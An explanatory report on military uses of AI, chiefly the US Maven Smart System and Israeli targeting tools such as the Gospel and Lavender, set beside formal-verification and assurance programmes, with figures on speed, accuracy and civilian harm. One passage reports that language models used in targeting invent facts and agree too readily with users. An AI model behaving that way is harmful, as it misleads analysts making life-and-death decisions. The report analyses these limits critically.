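# Military uses of artificial intelligence and the safe-AI programmes of the same states

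## What are military AI and safety-focused development?

Military AI is software that armed forces use to watch people and places, advise commanders, plan operations and guide weapons. Most recent systems learned their behaviour from data, while older ones followed rules that programmers wrote. Safety-focused development means showing that software will behave as its users need, and limiting its use where nobody can show this. The United States funds both, and one operation can involve both.

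In June 2025 the US Air Force joined DARPA, the research agency of the Department of Defense, in a project to apply mathematical proofs to the software of the MQ-9 Reaper, an armed drone that a crew flies from the ground. The project aims to find and remove exploitable flaws before the software goes into service, according to DARPA's *Accelerating cyber resilience* (2025). *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) lists drone video among the feeds for the Maven Smart System, a Palantir-built platform that US forces use to combine intelligence, find targets and plan strikes. At a September conference, Cameron Stanley, the department's chief digital and AI officer, credited Maven with helping US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days of the 2026 war with Iran, according to *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). Nobody has proved that the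 image-recognition models in such a platform label objects correctly. It is hard to see what such a proof would state, because no one has specified, in terms a computer can check, which arrangements of pixels show a missile launcher.

The Reaper proofs guard against hackers and software crashes, but a drone secured against both can still send its video to a model that mistakes a tractor for a launcher. This distinction resolves part of the puzzle, but it is still unclear whether a military willing to pay for such proofs takes comparable care to prevent recognition errors, where no proof is available.

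### Three kinds of military AI

Decision-support systems, such as Maven, gather data and recommend actions to a person, who decides. Surveillance and analysis systems turn recordings into searchable information. For example, software from the firm Primer picks out Russian speech in intercepted audio, then translates and summarises it. Autonomous weapons, once activated, select and engage targets without further human action. The Israeli Harpy, which homes in on radar transmitters, has done this for years.

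Computers have advised officers for half a century. According to *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026), decision-support systems in the 1970s used elaborate decision trees, to which developers gradually added expert knowledge. The best-known American success was DART, the Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool, which helped planners move forces from Europe to Saudi Arabia for the Gulf War in 1991. Its developers built the prototype in eight weeks. By a much-repeated estimate, DART had saved as much by 1995 as DARPA had spent on AI research in thirty years, though any such figure depends on a guess about what the transport would have cost without the tool. DART tested whether a plan was logistically feasible, and a sceptical planner could check the answer by counting ships and aircraft. Machine learning removed much of this ability to check. Developers now show a system many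 examples and let its internal settings adjust until the outputs fit, and no officer can read those settings as one could read a decision tree.

Wood and colleagues want people to discuss specific types of AI system rather than "AI" in general, because a fault in one type need not exist in another. Clearview AI's face recognition, which the firm has offered to Ukraine, may misidentify people, and may do so more often for some ethnic groups. This is much less of a concern with Primer's audio tool, which is more likely to flag a harmless local expression as suspicious. Software that recommends targets carries a risk of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation even when other evidence shows that it is wrong. A missile that picks its own target has no operator who could trust it too much at the moment of attack, so the concern is almost entirely its reliability.

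South Korea's Cheongeom anti-tank missile illustrates the question of reliability. In an emergency it can lock on to a fixed target without its operator, using an algorithm trained on more than 800,000 image frames. Wood and colleagues calculate that those frames would make at most nine and a quarter hours of film, and they doubt that this is enough. The comparison is a little unfair, because well-chosen stills of many vehicles in many kinds of weather vary far more than nine hours of continuous footage. But a buyer needs to know what the frames showed as well as how many there were.

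Real systems also cross the boundaries. Ukrainian firms sell modules that let a human-piloted drone finish its attack on its own when jamming cuts the radio link, so the same aircraft can become an autonomous weapon in mid-flight. Commanders now receive satellite images with the detected targets already marked, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026), so one product provides both surveillance and decision support. Tan (2026) complains in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. Much military AI also fits under none of the three headings. The US Air Force uses it to predict when parts will fail, and the Department of Defense uses it to search its own regulations. The division is still worth keeping, if only because people who use it have to specify which failure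 they mean.

### The targeting cycle

Most of the controversy concerns the targeting cycle, the steps of finding a possible target, identifying it, approving a strike, carrying it out and assessing the result. Suppose a drone films a long vehicle parked under trees. A person or a program must first notice it in hours of footage. Analysts then compare the footage with satellite images, intercepted radio and earlier sightings to try to work out whether it is a missile launcher or a timber lorry, and whose it is. A commander, usually with legal advice, decides whether the law and the orders in force permit an attack, estimates the harm to civilians, and chooses a weapon. A crew carries out the strike. Analysts then study new images to determine what the weapon hit and whether to attack again.

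Surveillance software mostly finds and identifies potential targets. Decision-support software can also help with much later stages of targeting. ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley* (2026) describes Maven as a single interface where users can identify targets, weigh response options and track outcomes. An autonomous weapon makes the final target selection itself, within limits that people set beforehand.

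An early mistake tends to carry through to later steps. If someone records the timber lorry as a launcher, the lawyer will assess the legality of striking a launcher, and the missile will hit the lorry as aimed. Assessment may uncover the error, but only after the strike. The speed of the first steps therefore matters. According to Defense One, Stanley told a September audience that commanders who used to wait hours for new satellite imagery now have it in minutes. He gave no figure for how much of the saved time goes to checking.

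### Specification, proof, testing and assurance

In safety engineering, a specification is a precise statement of what a system must or must not do. For example, the specification for an aircraft's flight controller, the computer that turns movements of the pilot's stick into movements of the control surfaces, might require it to answer every command within 20 milliseconds and never move the elevator beyond a set angle.

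Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a system meets a written specification under stated assumptions. Booz Allen, a consultancy with an interest in the method, reports in *The Math That Makes Technology Trustworthy* that Airbus used a tool called Astrée to confirm that the primary flight-control software of its A340 and A380 airliners had no run-time errors, such as division by zero. Such a result covers every input that the assumptions allow. It does not show that the software flies the aircraft well, because a program without run-time errors can still follow a bad control law.

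In test and evaluation, a military runs trials to decide whether a system works and is fit to field. For example, engineers run an aircraft's flight controller on a rig, and then test pilots take the aircraft into stalls, crosswinds and simulated engine failures. Trials can reveal problems that nobody thought to cover in the specification, but they cannot cover every possible input. A routine with only two 32-bit inputs has 2^64, or about 1.8 × 10^19, possible pairs of inputs, and testing them all at a billion a second would take some 585 years. *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust* (MacKenzie and Pottinger, 1997) reports that a Pentagon task force under the computer scientist Willis Ware had concluded by 1970 that no one could exhaustively test an operating system.

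Assurance is confidence, justified by proofs, tests and records, that a system will behave as required in its intended use. An aviation authority gets it for a flight controller by combining proofs and trial results with maintenance records and fault reports. Because assurance covers only the intended use, the same controller must be assured again for a heavier aircraft. The National Academies' *Assurance* adds that security against malicious attack is a more recent concern than correctness, and for an army it may be the harder one.

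A proof that software meets its specification rules out only the attacks that the specification covers. DARPA sometimes overstates what proof can do, as when it claims in a summary of its programmes that a proof that software does what it should, and nothing that it should not, "implies someone cannot hack it" (DARPA 2025). MacKenzie and Pottinger give an old counterexample. In the 1970s David Bell and Leonard LaPadula, at the Mitre Corporation, reduced military computer security to a set of rules. The main ones were that no program may read files above its clearance and that no program reading secret material may write to a less secret file. Suppose a top-secret program and an uncleared one share an unclassified file, and the computer refuses writes to a file while another program is reading it. The top-secret program can then send a message by reading the file at some moments and not at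 others. The uncleared program receives the message one bit at a time by trying to write to the file and noting each refusal. This breaks neither rule, so a system proved to obey both could still leak secrets through what specialists call a covert channel.

Safety-focused development now also covers frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models. Most are large language models, which learn from large amounts of text and can answer questions, summarise, write code and operate software tools. Because people may ask these models anything, nobody can write a full specification for them. Developers and government institutes therefore test them before release by setting them tasks, including dangerous ones such as helping with a cyberattack, and recording what they do. They also limit the models' use by giving only vetted customers access to some abilities or by forbidding certain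 purposes in the contract. Armed forces are already customers, and Defense One reports that the Department of Defense offers its staff models from Google, OpenAI and xAI through a portal called GenAI.mil.

### Where the two aims pull apart

The conflict between deploying military AI and assuring its safety is technical, institutional and political, and solving one of these problems may not help with the others.

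The technical difficulty is that learned models are hard to prove correct. An engineer can give the flight controller a precise requirement, such as "never beyond 25 degrees". An image model must label launchers as launchers, but the only full definition of a launcher is whatever competent people would call one. Researchers can prove narrower things, for instance that a slight change in brightness will not alter the label on a particular picture, but that label may already be wrong. Wood and colleagues call AI systems brittle and warn that wartime opponents will change the circumstances in ways the training data did not contain. A partial solution is to surround the model with conventional software and prove things about that software. Booz Allen describes tools that hold a language model to declared limits while it runs. Such a barrier might stop a drone from releasing a weapon outside a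 marked area, but it could not tell whether a vehicle inside the area was a launcher.

The institutional problem is time. DARPA puts developmental and cyber testing at 12 to 18 months for a typical software upgrade to an older weapon, and Stanley has said that the whole path from a first call for proposals to permission to run on Department of Defense networks could take 18 months. The Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, said in its January 2026 AI strategy that the newest commercial models should reach the forces within 30 days of public release. The periods are not directly comparable, because the longer one covers the purchase of a new system and the shorter one an update from an existing supplier. Still, a test programme built for the longer period will not fit into 30 days.

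In the same memo, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth promised to eliminate "blockers", in a sentence that goes on to mention test and evaluation. The sentence could mean that he wants obstacles to testing removed, but its ending, about "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", makes it more likely that he counts testing as an obstacle. He also asked officials to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means the fit between what a system does and what people intend. The argument for speed is a serious one, because older, slower ways of choosing targets also make mistakes, and soldiers may die while better software awaits approval. Stanley calls the established way of working the riskiest course of all. But neither man estimates how many errors shorter testing would let through, so the comparison of risks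 is only an assertion.

The political dispute is over who sets the limits on use. Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days, and the Department of War is to use models without supplier policies that restrict lawful military applications. One argument for this approach is that governments, unlike software companies, answer to courts and voters for the use of force. Another is that a commander can hardly plan around terms that a supplier may change. The arguments against it are that law tends to lag behind new technology and that the developer may know better than the customer where the model fails. Better proofs that a system meets its specification would not settle this dispute, because it is about who gets to write the specification.

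### Armed forces as early buyers of assurance

The US military provided much of the early money for formal verification, as MacKenzie and Pottinger show. In the 1960s new "time-sharing" computers held several users' data at once, and defence officials feared that an uncleared user would read secret files. Teams whose job was to break into such systems succeeded every time. In 1972 an Air Force panel under the consultant James Anderson estimated that the lack of secure shared machines cost $100 million a year, and proposed an $8 million research programme. Government grants then supported a decade of verification work at SRI International in California. Britain's written policy went further. Its Interim Defence Standard 00-55 of 1991 required proof for the systems most critical to safety, according to a chronology in *Shelves of Technical Books*, a personal bibliography.

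Demand for formal methods continues, and a US Senate committee has directed the Defense Department to write a strategy for moving DARPA's research on them into production. *Provable Security*, a set of slides by a Pentagon official (Shull, 2026), reports over 20 successful transfers of the technology to acquisition programmes. Some people also move between the programmes. *The Great Security Update*, an episode of the Cognitive Revolution podcast, introduces Kathleen Fisher, who led a DARPA programme on hack-resistant military vehicles, as the next head of Britain's research agency ARIA. Proof may also save time, as DARPA expects the Reaper project to move checking into the development stage and so shorten the long test cycle at the end. That would ease the institutional conflict for this type of software, but DARPA made the forecast when the project still had about 24 months to run.

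In late 1976 a team under Western Union won the contract for Autodin II, a secure military data network with a formally verified core. The request for proposals did not properly define its requirements, and the parties went to court over the meaning of "formal specification". The network won its security certification two and a half years late, and the Defense Department cancelled it in 1982 amid doubts about its cost and its ability to survive an attack. Forty-four years later, Shull still lists similar obstacles to formal verification: a shortage of experts, a belief that proof costs too much, and the absence of any clear policy that rewards it.

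All these buyers wanted proofs about conventional software. Shull proposes five levels of assurance, from an automatic description of a program's architecture up to proofs of security against defined threats. None mentions a trained model. DARPA's research programme Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning is aimed at that gap and tries to build learning systems that a military could trust. The U.S. Army's *Correct by Construction for LSCOA* lists it among the new programmes whose direction the Army can still influence.

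## How does AI-assisted targeting work?

American targeting staffs already depend on trained models that nobody has proved correct, and they use them through the Maven Smart System. Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017 to bring AI to its forces, includes computer-vision models that detect objects in images. The Maven Smart System is the platform that shows soldiers what those models have detected. Much of what the public knows about its functions comes from *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank.

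### One vehicle, from image to strike

Before anyone looks at the long vehicle under the trees, which may be a missile launcher or a timber lorry, the platform combines data from many sources. In 2024 US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, connected 179 sources to its copy of the platform. Such sources can include drone video, radar images, intercepted signals and documents. Conventional software does much of the combining by converting formats and putting everything on one map, while people decide which sources to connect. This saves a great deal of labour. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who ran Project Maven until late 2021, has said that people once spent 97 per cent of their time collecting data and 3 per cent analysing it. But a position that is ten minutes old can put the vehicle on the wrong side of a village, and the map may show two vehicles if a drone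 and a satellite both detected it.

A computer-vision model then searches the images. It has learned from many labelled pictures, and when part of a new image resembles them closely enough, the platform draws a yellow box around it and labels it. The model can miss a launcher or mistake a lorry for one. Which error is more common depends partly on how close a resemblance the developers require. A stricter requirement reduces false alarms but leaves more real launchers unmarked. Armies accept these errors because they have far more imagery than their analysts can review. In 2022 the chief technology officer of Maxar, a commercial satellite firm, told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the firm's images.

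An analyst now accepts, corrects or rejects the label. The danger is automation bias. One officer described his own agreement with the algorithm as "Accept. Accept. Accept." (Kraus, 2026, *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of the journalist Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*).

Even a correct label can lead to a mistaken strike. In 2019, while US special forces raided the Syrian compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, a Maven model detected a nearby vehicle that human observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack, which killed two men and tore off the arm of a third. The survivor says they were farm labourers driving home from an olive press, according to *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars. The US military rejected his claim and has not released the results of a second review.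 If he is right, the model detected the vehicle correctly, and the mistake was to treat it as a threat, a judgement the model had not been assigned to make.

The staff must also decide whether the law permits an attack. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), lists this legal check among the steps that soldiers practise with the platform. According to CSIS, the Defense Department's public demonstrations go straight from selecting a detected object to choosing a weapon, so a viewer could easily miss that the legal check exists.

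To help officers choose a weapon, an algorithm lists the aircraft and launchers in the area and ranks them by constraints such as time to strike, distance and fuel. If a fighter is 80 kilometres away with fuel for one pass, and a rocket battery could fire within four minutes, the software would probably put the battery first. An officer can check this recommendation with a map and a fuel table, much as planners could check DART's answers in 1991. The ranking can still be wrong if the battery fired its last rocket an hour ago and has not reported it. A ranking based only on time, distance and fuel also takes no account of nearby buildings, such as a farmhouse beside the trees.

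*Beyond Targeting*, a later CSET study (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), explains that after a person orders the strike, the software sends the target's details and the fire order directly to the artillery's computers. Cameron Stanley said in March 2026 that people used to move detections by hand between eight or nine systems to get from detection to action. Automatic transfer eliminates copying errors, which could send a rocket to the wrong place, but it also removes the people who might have noticed that the coordinates were in a village.

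Finally, drones or satellites observe the site again, and the platform stores the damage assessment. Analysts have to identify the vehicle from scorched metal, and someone who expects a launcher may well see one. If analysts check only whether the strike destroyed its target, they will record a success even if the target was a timber lorry.

### What large language models add

An analyst can ask a large language model in plain English when the vehicle first appeared and what else has moved near it. Until 2025, Sean Batir was Maven's chief technology officer at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses imagery for the US government. He told Manson that language models can find patterns over time in thousands of detections, and that they help analysts interpret an enemy's intent and develop courses of action. The evidence is stronger for some functions than for others.

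| Function of the language model | Evidence that it exists |
|---|---|
| Answering questions about documents that staff upload | Unpublished Palantir documentation that CSIS reviewed |
| Assistants with access to an organisation's own information and tools | The same documentation |
| A tool with which staff build and test their own functions without writing code | The same documentation |
| A searchable library of the rules for sharing intelligence with allies | The same documentation |
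| Finding patterns across thousands of detections | Batir's account to Manson |
| Interpreting an enemy's intent | Batir's account to Manson |
| Drafting courses of action | Batir's account, and a Palantir demonstration of 2023 |
| Answering questions about detections from other firms' AI and suggesting next steps | Examples in a Palantir blog post of March 2026 |
| Taking a plan from first question to action in one chat window | The 2023 demonstration only |

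The demonstration showed an invented scenario with capabilities that Palantir was still planning. The documentation is better evidence that a tool exists, but it also comes from the seller and does not show how well the tool performs. Terrill reports that, according to defense officials, Maven processes about 6 million pages of text a day. With 100,000 users, that would be about 60 pages each, which is plausible for staff who summarise reports and is little evidence that Maven plans battles.

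Language models also introduce new errors. They sometimes invent facts or agree too readily with the user, and the US military knows of these faults but lacks sufficient fixes, according to GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026). Errors in the detections can also carry over into the patterns a language model draws from them. If the vision model regularly mistakes one make of timber lorry for a launcher, the language model may report that launchers gather every morning at a sawmill. That error would be harder to catch than a single false detection, because the analyst would see a fluent summary instead of the images.

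Anthropic's Claude was the first model to fill this role, and it did so until a dispute over how the military could use it. Il Foglio's *Trump over dinner with Amodei* (2026) reports that OpenAI has since replaced Claude.

### The speed figures

The most quoted figure comes from Scarlet Dragon, a series of exercises in which the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps and its suppliers developed the platform. Probasco reported that the corps, with roughly 20 people in its targeting cell, could match the cell of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which had more than 2,000 staff. Many officers regard the 2003 cell as the most efficient in American history.

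She set out to learn how the Army had managed to build the software, not to measure how many staff it saved. She interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024, and her team watched one development exercise. She left out the details of how the system works in use because it was still operational, so readers cannot tell whether "match" refers to targets per hour, minutes per target or something else. The two numbers may also count different things. Twenty is the size of the cell itself, while the 2003 figure seems to include everyone who supported the cell. The newer cell had support too, since suppliers' engineers worked beside the soldiers at the exercises and at least 21 companies contributed to the system. The 2003 cell was also fighting a war, whereas the exercises ended with live fire at practice targets. Later accounts disagree on the date. Mikolic-Torreira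 and Probasco give 2022, and CSIS gives the exercises of 2023 and 2024. A large saving in staff still seems likely, since the platform replaced so much copying and searching, but this evidence is too weak to establish a factor of one hundred.

CSIS relays a claim by an anonymous NGA official in Manson's book that computer vision made targeting ten times faster and language models made it five times faster again. Manson told GZERO Media that the system could process around 1,000 targets a day before language models and 5,000 afterwards. These figures describe capacity and come from someone inside the programme, and no published trial supports them.

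The war with Iran allows a rough check of the supposed capacity. Vision of Humanity cites Central Command for 1,000 targets struck on the opening day, but the whole 38-day campaign struck 13,000, an average of about 340 a day, or a fifteenth of that capacity. Something other than software must have limited the pace of strikes for most of the war, presumably the supply of aircraft, munitions and targets worth hitting.

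The first day's total is weaker evidence than it looks that Maven sped up targeting. CSIS calls that total, more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven, but names no earlier campaign for comparison. Officials put the total after 96 hours at more than 2,000, so the next three days together added about as many targets as the first. One would expect this if planners had prepared much of the first day's list long in advance. The published totals do not separate targets prepared in advance from those the software found that day.

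All these figures measure output, partly because General Michael Kurilla, the corps commander who championed the project, judged its developers by the efficiency of targeting. Army leaders later set a goal of 1,000 "high-quality decisions" an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target. If one cell of 20 people made them all, each decision would get 72 seconds of one person's time. Speed can save lives, for example when a launcher is about to fire. But if the error rate stays the same, more targets mean more mistakes. At a hypothetical error rate of 2 per cent, 1,000 targets a day would include 20 wrong ones, and 5,000 would include 100.

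### What is known about accuracy

CSIS writes that Maven can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality" but gives no accuracy figure to support this. The few public accuracy figures are old and hard to compare.

The earliest accuracy figure is from December 2017, when the Maven team sent an algorithm to the Middle East to analyse video from ScanEagle drones. After a week it could identify people, vehicles and types of building with an accuracy of about 80 per cent, according to Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*, which took the number from Defense One. In the same month the team deployed algorithms in Somalia, where special forces found the software useless and disconnected it. Kraus reports that a contractor later helped them get some value from it, but that more than half of its detections were still wrong.

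Both numbers could be true, because "accuracy" can mean different things. If a village has ten vehicles and a model puts boxes on eight of them, its recall, the share of vehicles it found, is 80 per cent. If it also puts boxes on ten sheds and boulders, its precision, the share of its boxes that are right, is eight out of eighteen, or 44 per cent. A targeting staff needs both to be high, because a model with poor recall misses launchers that can then fire, and one with poor precision adds sheds to the list of possible targets.

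The only public comparison of Maven with human analysts dates from around 2024. In tests, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, against 84 per cent for analysts working with the 18th Airborne Corps, according to *Maven, a system that analyzes satellite data to identify targets*. The trained analysts therefore also failed about one time in six. Maven's success rate fell outside deserts, which had supplied much of its training data.

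A commander needs to know how the model and the analysts perform together, which depends on how the staff divide the work. The following estimates assume that the percentages are shares of real objects found, and that the model and the analysts make unrelated mistakes. If analysts look only at what the model has boxed, the pair will find 0.60 × 0.84, or about 50 per cent of the objects, which is worse than either alone. If the analysts also search all the images themselves, the pair will miss only 0.40 × 0.16, or about 6 per cent, but this saves none of the labour that the model was meant to save. Neither result is a forecast, because in practice the model and the analysts will miss some of the same objects, such as well-hidden launchers.

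Soldiers in Scarlet Dragon noticed that an algorithm got worse when the weather changed, and worked with the developers to improve it. Operators have also switched algorithms off after seeing their accuracy drop, which Probasco regards as justified scepticism. The programme used a contractor, the MORSE Corporation, for continuous testing and evaluation, so newer measurements almost certainly exist. The current models may be much better than those of 2024. Outsiders cannot check this, so they cannot assume that the 60 per cent figure describes the system that US forces used in Iran.

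It is even harder to find out whether Maven has made strikes less harmful. Supporters have some real cases. During one early raid, an algorithm detected a person hiding in bushes whom all the human screeners had missed. A member of the Maven team has argued that ten civilians killed by a US drone strike in Kabul in 2021 would have lived if Maven's models had been ready for the drone's camera feed. He may be right, but nobody ran the models on that footage at the time. Shabibi, however, looked at Somalia after Maven's arrival and found no evidence that it had reduced harm. Strikes and civilian deaths both rose, though Bureau of AI's *Project Maven AI detection preceded a 2019 U.S. strike in Syria* points out that changes in US policy contributed. The number of these strikes that used Maven is classified, so the Somali figures cannot show whether the software caused or prevented deaths.

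### Adoption from 2017 to 2026

Project Maven grew out of a $120,000 demonstration. A San Francisco start-up trained a model on unclassified drone video, and the model put a white dot on the screen whenever a certain object appeared. The demonstration impressed Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, who approved the project in April 2017. By the end of 2018, the project had reached more than 60 sites, at least eight of them in Afghanistan.

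Google was an early partner in Maven. When its employees learned of the work in 2018, many protested, and the company decided not to renew its contract. Google's algorithms supported operations in Afghanistan until the contract ended in 2019, and the Maven team kept using them afterwards, with another firm maintaining them. According to Kraus, this stopped in early 2020, when Apple bought that firm.

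Early users viewed Maven's detections in the software they already used for drone video. From 2018, Cukor asked several organisations to build a dedicated program, and Palantir's winning prototype became the Maven Smart System. In the summer of 2020, the 18th Airborne Corps tested the whole targeting process at its base in North Carolina. According to OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024), a program identified a decommissioned tank in satellite images, soldiers confirmed the choice, and the system sent a message to a HIMARS rocket launcher. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco write that this first experiment "did not go especially well".

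Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 established Maven's reputation. By May of that year, the corps was frequently passing "points of interest" to Ukrainian forces, a term that avoided implying that the United States was choosing targets in a war it had not joined. With Maven's help, the corps sent 70 of these on some days and 267 on its busiest day.

Spending on the system and its number of users then grew quickly. In May 2024 Palantir won a five-year contract to extend it to thousands of users at five combatant commands, the headquarters that run US operations in a region or a field such as space (Albon, 2024, *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*). A year later the ceiling on the company's Maven contract passed $1 billion and the system had more than 20,000 users. Harper reports that James Mazol, a senior Pentagon official, put the number at about 50,000 in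 January 2026 and over 100,000 that September. He did not say how many use it daily. About 5,500 people in the Marine Corps used it in the month before an August training meeting, and since 1 October a new licence has opened it to every Marine command, including the reserves.

NATO bought its own version from Palantir in the spring of 2025, for the command that runs the alliance's operations, and Britain has a separate agreement with the company. Members of the alliance had already taken part in a Scarlet Dragon exercise in 2023. The platform can limit each user to the data their role and clearance allow, which makes it easier to share with allies.

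For years the Maven Smart System relied on shorter-term money, even though part of Project Maven had moved to the NGA as a program of record, meaning an approved purchase with its own place in the US budget. On 9 March 2026 Steve Feinberg, the deputy secretary of defense, ordered officials to give the system the same status by the end of the fiscal year, on 30 September. He wrote that this would provide "stable funding and resourcing", according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). Eight days before the deadline, Harper still described the change as an order.

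The 2027 budget request contains $2.3 billion for the Maven Smart System and the Joint Fires Network, a related battle-management platform. CSIS quotes the budget documents, so it is a better guide to this figure than Il Foglio, which assigns the whole sum to Maven. The two platforms are meant to help connect the sensors and weapons of all the services and their allies. In April 2025 Congress's auditors, the Government Accountability Office, found that the Pentagon had neither a framework to guide this larger effort nor concrete goals for it.

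### Planning as a neglected use

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco argue that commanders could gain as much from AI in other kinds of staff work as they have in targeting. One of their two examples is ammunition supply. Artillery that finds targets faster also runs out of shells faster, and resupply still depends on emails, phone calls and spreadsheets. Units report their stocks and expected needs for up to three days ahead, but these reports are reputed to be incomplete and inaccurate. Maven already contains the planned targets. If it also held current stocks and road conditions, it could keep a draft order up to date and plan deliveries much as a parcel company does.

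Their other example is the air tasking cycle, the process by which a headquarters plans a day of air strikes. Staff match every target with a weapon, an aircraft and a crew, then arrange refuelling, escorts and radio frequencies. This takes 72 hours, as it has since the Vietnam War, so three or four days pass between a commander's guidance and the strike even when everything works. Staff have recently built the target list in Excel and PowerPoint, and commands can end up with different versions, which the two authors see as a risk to civilians and friendly troops. One of them watched General Tommy Franks lose patience with the delay during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when he wanted to hit existing targets that had suddenly become important. Commanders keep a few aircraft on alert for urgent cases, but otherwise detecting a launcher in minutes helps little if the plan for the next three days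 is already full.

One advantage of this proposal, which it does not stress, is that conventional software can check a draft flight plan. The plan has to follow rules that people can write down, such as that no aircraft may be in two places at once and that every aircraft must reach its tanker before it runs out of fuel. Software cannot check the label assigned to a vehicle in this way. A plan that passes every check can still send a crew to bomb the wrong building if the target list is wrong.

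The promised gains are less certain. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe tools that do not exist yet, and their hope that 20 people could again do the work of 2,000 rests on the flawed Scarlet Dragon comparison. They expect the software to be easier than the data, much of which sits in spreadsheets and slides that individual units keep in their own formats. They want the Pentagon to make this data available first.

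The Pentagon seems to agree with much of this. Stanley said in September that the department was "really good" at tactical uses of AI but did not understand its own supply data well enough to prepare for a war of 90 or 180 days. Maven is now expanding into logistics, readiness and budgeting, so planning may not stay neglected for long.

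## How does surveillance become a list of targets?

An analyst who doubts that a vehicle under trees is a missile launcher can zoom in, look up last week's satellite image or send another drone. A good enough picture would show what the vehicle is. Software that scores people infers whether a man belongs to an armed group from records of whom he calls, where his phone goes and who shares his chat groups. An analyst can't check that inference with a better picture, because a photograph of him buying bread, for example, would look the same whether or not he was a member.

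The score measures how closely a person's records match patterns in the records of people whom intelligence officers have already identified as members of a group. Members phone one another, so the method can find real ones, but their brothers, doctors and landlords phone them too. Better evidence may exist, such as an intercepted order or a captured membership list, but finding it usually takes much longer than taking another picture. A strike may not reveal the mistake either, because a man's body seldom shows whether he was a member, whereas wreckage can show that a lorry carried timber.

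Israel's war in Gaza is the best-documented case, although most of the public evidence comes from the Israeli army or from anonymous officers who served in it.

### The Gospel and the supply of targets

The Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, recommends buildings and other physical targets. RUSI, a London defence think tank, lists its reported inputs as drone footage, intercepted communications, open-source information and data on the movements of individuals and large groups. The Jerusalem Post, summarising a Washington Post investigation, reports that the algorithms produce coordinates of tunnels and rockets, and that recommendations go into a "target bank" if they pass an analyst's vetting.

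Finding a rocket launcher is mostly object recognition. But *‘A mass assassination factory’*, a November 2023 investigation by +972 Magazine and the Israeli outlet Local Call that drew on seven current and former intelligence personnel, reports that the Gospel also recommends the homes of suspected members of Hamas and Islamic Jihad as targets. A house's appearance doesn't show who lives there, so recommending one depends on a judgement about a person.

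The best-known figure comes from Aviv Kochavi, a former Israeli chief of staff. He said that in the May 2021 operation the "machine" produced 100 new targets a day, in a territory where the army had sometimes produced 50 a year. *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* (2026) converts this into an increase of 72,900 per cent, and rightly warns that the figure measures target production, not air strikes. The conversion is also doubtful because the operation lasted only 11 days, and nobody knows whether the system could have found new targets at that rate for a year.

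According to strike totals collected by +972 Magazine, Israel struck 15,000 targets in the first 35 days of the war that began in October 2023. That is about 430 a day, compared with about 136 a day in 2021 and at most 122 a day in 2014. Intelligence sources said that the air force had run out of targets of military value in those earlier operations. The supply of targets had clearly increased by 2023, and the Gospel is one possible cause.

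The other possible explanation is that the army became willing to bomb more kinds of targets. A security official told +972 Magazine that in earlier operations the army did not regularly mark the homes of junior Hamas members. The army said that 1,329 of its first 2,687 targets were "power targets", a category that includes high-rises and public buildings. Several sources said the army struck these to make civilians put pressure on Hamas, while the air force's chief of staff told reporters that every such attack had a legitimate military target. The published totals do not show how many targets came from software and how many from wider rules on what to bomb. The two probably reinforced each other, because a tool that finds the homes of junior members is of little use unless the air force is willing to bomb them.

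### What officers said about Lavender

Lavender is a system that scores people. Abraham (2024), in *‘Lavender’*, based his account of it on six intelligence officers who had served in the war and worked with such tools. They said the system marked suspected members, of any rank, of the armed wings of Hamas and Islamic Jihad, and that it marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians in the first weeks. The army gave officers sweeping approval to adopt the list without examining the raw intelligence behind each name. One officer said he normally spent about 20 seconds on a target, enough to confirm that it was a man. Abraham writes that the officers knew the system made errors in about 10 per cent of cases.

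At 20 seconds each, one officer could review 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour shifts. Even an officer free of automation bias could hardly establish in 20 seconds whether a man belonged to an armed group.

An error also endangered people other than the man targeted. Abraham's sources said the army usually attacked the men at home at night, with their families present, and used a system called "Where's Daddy?" to track them there. Two sources said early rules allowed attacks expected to kill 15 or 20 civilians along with one junior operative.

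The Lieber Institute, a centre for the law of war at West Point, describes the reported output as a score from 1 to 100 for each Palestinian, with phone numbers and home addresses for the suspects. Someone then has to choose the score above which a person becomes a suspect.

Lavender's exact inputs are not public. Three often-quoted examples are sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and moving house frequently. They come from *The Human-Machine Team*, a 2021 book by an author whom Abraham identifies as the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit. In the passage Common Dreams quotes, they are features that someone could use to build such a system. TRT World's *How Israeli military’s AI is marking Gaza children, civilians for death* presents them as Lavender's actual criteria, which the evidence does not establish. If Lavender does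 use similar features, the war would have made it less accurate. By late November 2023 the fighting had displaced 1.7 million people within Gaza, so a recent change of address distinguished almost nobody from the rest of the population.

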